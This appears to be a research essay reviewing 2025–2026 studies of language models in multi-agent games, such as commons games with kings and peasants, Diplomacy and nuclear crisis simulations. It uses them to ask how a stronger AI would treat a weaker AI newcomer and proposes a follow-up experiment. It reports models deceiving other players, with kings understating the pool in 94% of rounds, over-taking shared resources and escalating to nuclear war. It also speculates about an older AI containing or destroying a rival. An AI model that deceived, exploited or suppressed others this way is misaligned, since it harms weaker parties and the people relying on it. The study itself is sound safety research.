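*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested how a powerful player treats weaker ones that share a resource with it. Four players draw on a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, but the pool is permanently lost if less than $12 remains. In one version, three "peasants" can each take up to $30, and then a "king" can take as much of the rest as it likes. A player's score for the round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left in the pool.

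The king scores much higher if it limits what it takes. Suppose the peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king takes it all, it scores 25 and the game is over. If it takes $15, it scores 5 for that money and 15 for its share of the remaining $60, which then grows back to $120. By doing this for 11 rounds and taking everything in the last, it scores 245.

Borah ran each version five times with each of 11 models. In every run, all four players were copies of the same model. The table shows six of the models. A "boss" moves last, like the king, but can't take more than $30.

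| Model | Runs lasting 12 rounds, equal players | With a boss | With a king | Average share of the remainder the king took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Of the other five models, only Gemini 3.1 Flash preserved the pool in every run with a king, and the king took 15% of the remainder on average.

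GPT-4o-mini's king took nearly everything, even though this hurt the king as well as the peasants. Borah used a separate quiz to check whether the models understood the game, and all six in the table usually picked the better long-term strategy. A superintelligence would probably be much better at acting on what it knows, so this kind of collapse is weak evidence of how one would treat a newcomer. But GPT-5 did worse with a king than the less capable GPT-4o, so more capable models were not reliably more restrained.

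The GPT-5 results also show why the weaker side may not trust the stronger. GPT-5's peasants took more than a sustainable share in 8% of their turns under a boss and 64% under a king. Borah found that some reasoned that cooperating was pointless when the king could take whatever they left. A newcomer that expects an older party to seize its resources might likewise use them up or hide them, even if the older party meant to leave it alone.

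In another version, the king told the peasants how much the pool contained and could lie about it. Across the six models, kings gave a false figure in 94% of rounds. Most understated the amount, which would encourage the peasants to take less and leave more for the king.

Human kings in an earlier experiment took $18.16 on average. In their first round, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40, GPT-5's took $25.80 and GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60. The humans played only one round, so they had no future income to protect. Four of the six models took more than the humans did, even though they had 11 more rounds to play.

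The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to explain this. When Borah replaced them with "Agent D" and "Agent A" in tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both models behaved almost exactly as before. But the king in this game can't kill the peasants and they can't overthrow it, so the game tests how a stronger party handles resources when weaker ones can't threaten it.

### Different models, and copies of one model

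*When Agents Lie* (2026) reports on repeated games in which different models played together. In one, diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order something expensive. When Meta's Llama played in a group of mostly Claude players, it scored 2.6 to 2.8 points less than they did on average. But Llama did better than the Claude players in its group in a game where players choose whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. We can't tell from these gaps whether any model meant to exploit another, since a player can also fall behind by playing badly.

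Researchers have also used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory and negotiate in private. As *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out, players have to form alliances even though one side's gain is another's loss. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets language models play the game without special training. Larger models did best, though smaller ones played adequately.

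Diplomacy can show how models choose and abandon allies. But the game ends when one player holds 18 of the 34 supply centres, so it can't show how a winner would treat the weaker players if it had to go on living beside them.

*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) describes a variant called Welfare Diplomacy, which is more useful here. Each year, players score one point for every supply centre they hold and lose one for every army or fleet, and the game ends after a fixed number of years with no single winner. Suppose a player with eight centres and three armies could conquer a ninth centre by keeping two extra armies for two years. Over four years it would score 3 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 18 points, compared with 20 if it left its neighbour alone. Because attacking would lower its score, an attack would be evidence about the model as well as the rules.

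Some researchers have reported that models favour or protect other models. Experiments with copies of one model need particular care, because copies working together on a shared task also have the same goal, which can remove any conflict between them.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the two sides' combined score is 6 for peace, 5 for a one-sided attack and 2 for a war. Two copies that cared only about this combined score should each keep the peace whatever the other does, but a party that cared only about its own score should attack. So we can't infer from the copies' cooperation that either would spare a rival with different goals.

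Copies of the same model can fight if their instructions set them against each other, since sharing a design doesn't give them a common interest in who wins. In Payne's games, two copies of Claude escalated to nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one had defeated the other by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as rival states in ancient China, each with its own character and aims.

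### Questions about cosmic norms

An older party might restrain itself if it cared about the wishes of Bostrom's cosmic host. Chakrabarti's 2026 tests, reported in *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, examined whether present models give those wishes any weight. He ran 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and myth, most of them three times with each model. In each scenario, the model chose whether to put human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the host's norms first.

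Claude models tended to favour human welfare, and GPT models tended to favour reducing suffering. Claude Opus models chose the host's norms 3% to 7% of the time, GPT models 0% to 11%, and Gemini 3 Pro 18%.

Chakrabarti then added a set of written principles to the prompt. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* explains that he produced them using six simulated delegates with different ethical views, one of whom spoke for the host. One version of the principles assumed a 90% chance that the host exists. With these principles, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms 17 percentage points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 chose them only 3 points more often, or about three answers in 90. Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 points less often, but nearly all of those answers shifted to reducing suffering.

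Another version left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only the idea that an agent should choose policies it would want similar agents to follow. This moved Gemini 3 Pro by 25 points, so the model may have been responding to the argument and not just to the mention of aliens and simulations. But this version also dropped a rule that gave priority to preventing suffering, which might explain part of the change.

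Models also kept returning to human concerns in longer conversations. Chakrabarti had two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debate the host, and the copy meant to be more sympathetic soon gave in to the critic. Even Gemini justified its most cosmic proposals by saying they would help our civilisation survive.

An older AI on Earth that kept this outlook might protect a newcomer that helped people and suppress one that endangered them, without caring about the newcomer itself. But the tests don't show how deeply any model holds these views. Chakrabarti notes that training a model on the principles might affect it much more than putting them in a prompt.

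### How much carries over to a far stronger AI

Most of these models were playing assigned roles. Payne's briefing, for example, described one leader as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. Each model played both leaders in much the same style, so the roles don't explain why Claude and GPT-5.2 behaved differently. The roles could still explain what all the models had in common, such as their refusal to concede.

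The instructions also give the model its goal. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt for a game between nations that describes points as "the only metric" for judging the player's performance. A model that exploits its neighbour under those instructions may only be following them. An older AI would bring its own goals to the encounter, and we would need to know what they are.

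Small changes in wording also matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites earlier work in which models' decisions in a crisis changed when researchers reworded the prompt or simply ran it again. Five runs are too few to account for this variation. A king that spared the pool only 55% of the time would have a 5% chance of sparing it in all five runs.

The models were also trained on a great deal of writing about human strategy. Payne suggests that they may treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable because much Cold War writing did. An alien AI would not have been trained on this writing. An older AI on Earth would be more likely to share the tendency, since its makers might have trained it on human text.

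None of the models had a decisive strategic advantage outside the game, or anything of its own to lose, so we can't use these experiments to estimate how often a superintelligence would destroy a newcomer. They do give us reason to doubt that restraint observed under one set of conditions will continue under others. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed when it faced a deadline, and GPT-5's changed when the rules removed the cap on what it could take. An AI that tolerated others while it was weak might behave differently once it was strong, even if it had never hidden its intentions.

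### A more direct test

A better experiment would give a model real control over another AI inside a closed computer network. The model could be doing an ordinary job, such as allocating chips and electricity, when it discovers a new AI using some of them. The new AI should be a separately trained model with a different goal. The older AI could leave it alone, limit it, shut it down or offer it a deal.

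The researchers would also need to vary what the newcomer takes and whether it can catch up. The figures below use the earlier example, where destroying the newcomer uses 5 units, containing it uses 3 before counting any remaining risk, and the older party would lose 500,000 if overtaken.

| The newcomer | Loss if left alone | Loss if contained | Loss if destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 2 units and can never catch up | 2 | 3 | 5 |
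| Takes 100 units and can never catch up | 100 | 3 | 5 |
| Takes 2 units, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of overtaking if free and 1 in 100,000 if contained | 502 | 8 | 5 |

A party that only minimised its losses would leave the first newcomer alone, contain the second and destroy the third. A model that destroyed the first would be more hostile than its interests required. If it contained the third, it would give up 3 units to keep the newcomer alive. The researchers could then increase the units lost to monitoring until the model chose differently, which would show roughly how much it valued the newcomer's survival.

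Experiments on how AI systems treat rivals shouldn't tell the model to minimise its losses, because its choice would then show only that it could follow the instruction. The scoring should also give some credit for compromise. In the strategy game in *Age of LLM* (2026), for example, both sides get a point if they agree to peace, and a player that accepts an ultimatum gets half a point, while an ordinary defeat earns nothing.

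Researchers could check that the wording wasn't causing the results by describing the same situation in several ways and languages and shuffling the order of the options. They would need about 400 runs per condition to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often the model destroyed the newcomer. Some runs could include a deadline, and others could mention that a stronger AI might later read the record.

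The same set-up could test promises. Before a model learned whether it would be the older party or the newcomer, the researchers could ask it what the stronger side should leave the weaker. They could then give the model the stronger position and see whether it kept to its answer. In other runs, the model could choose to make its promise binding before learning which side it was on.
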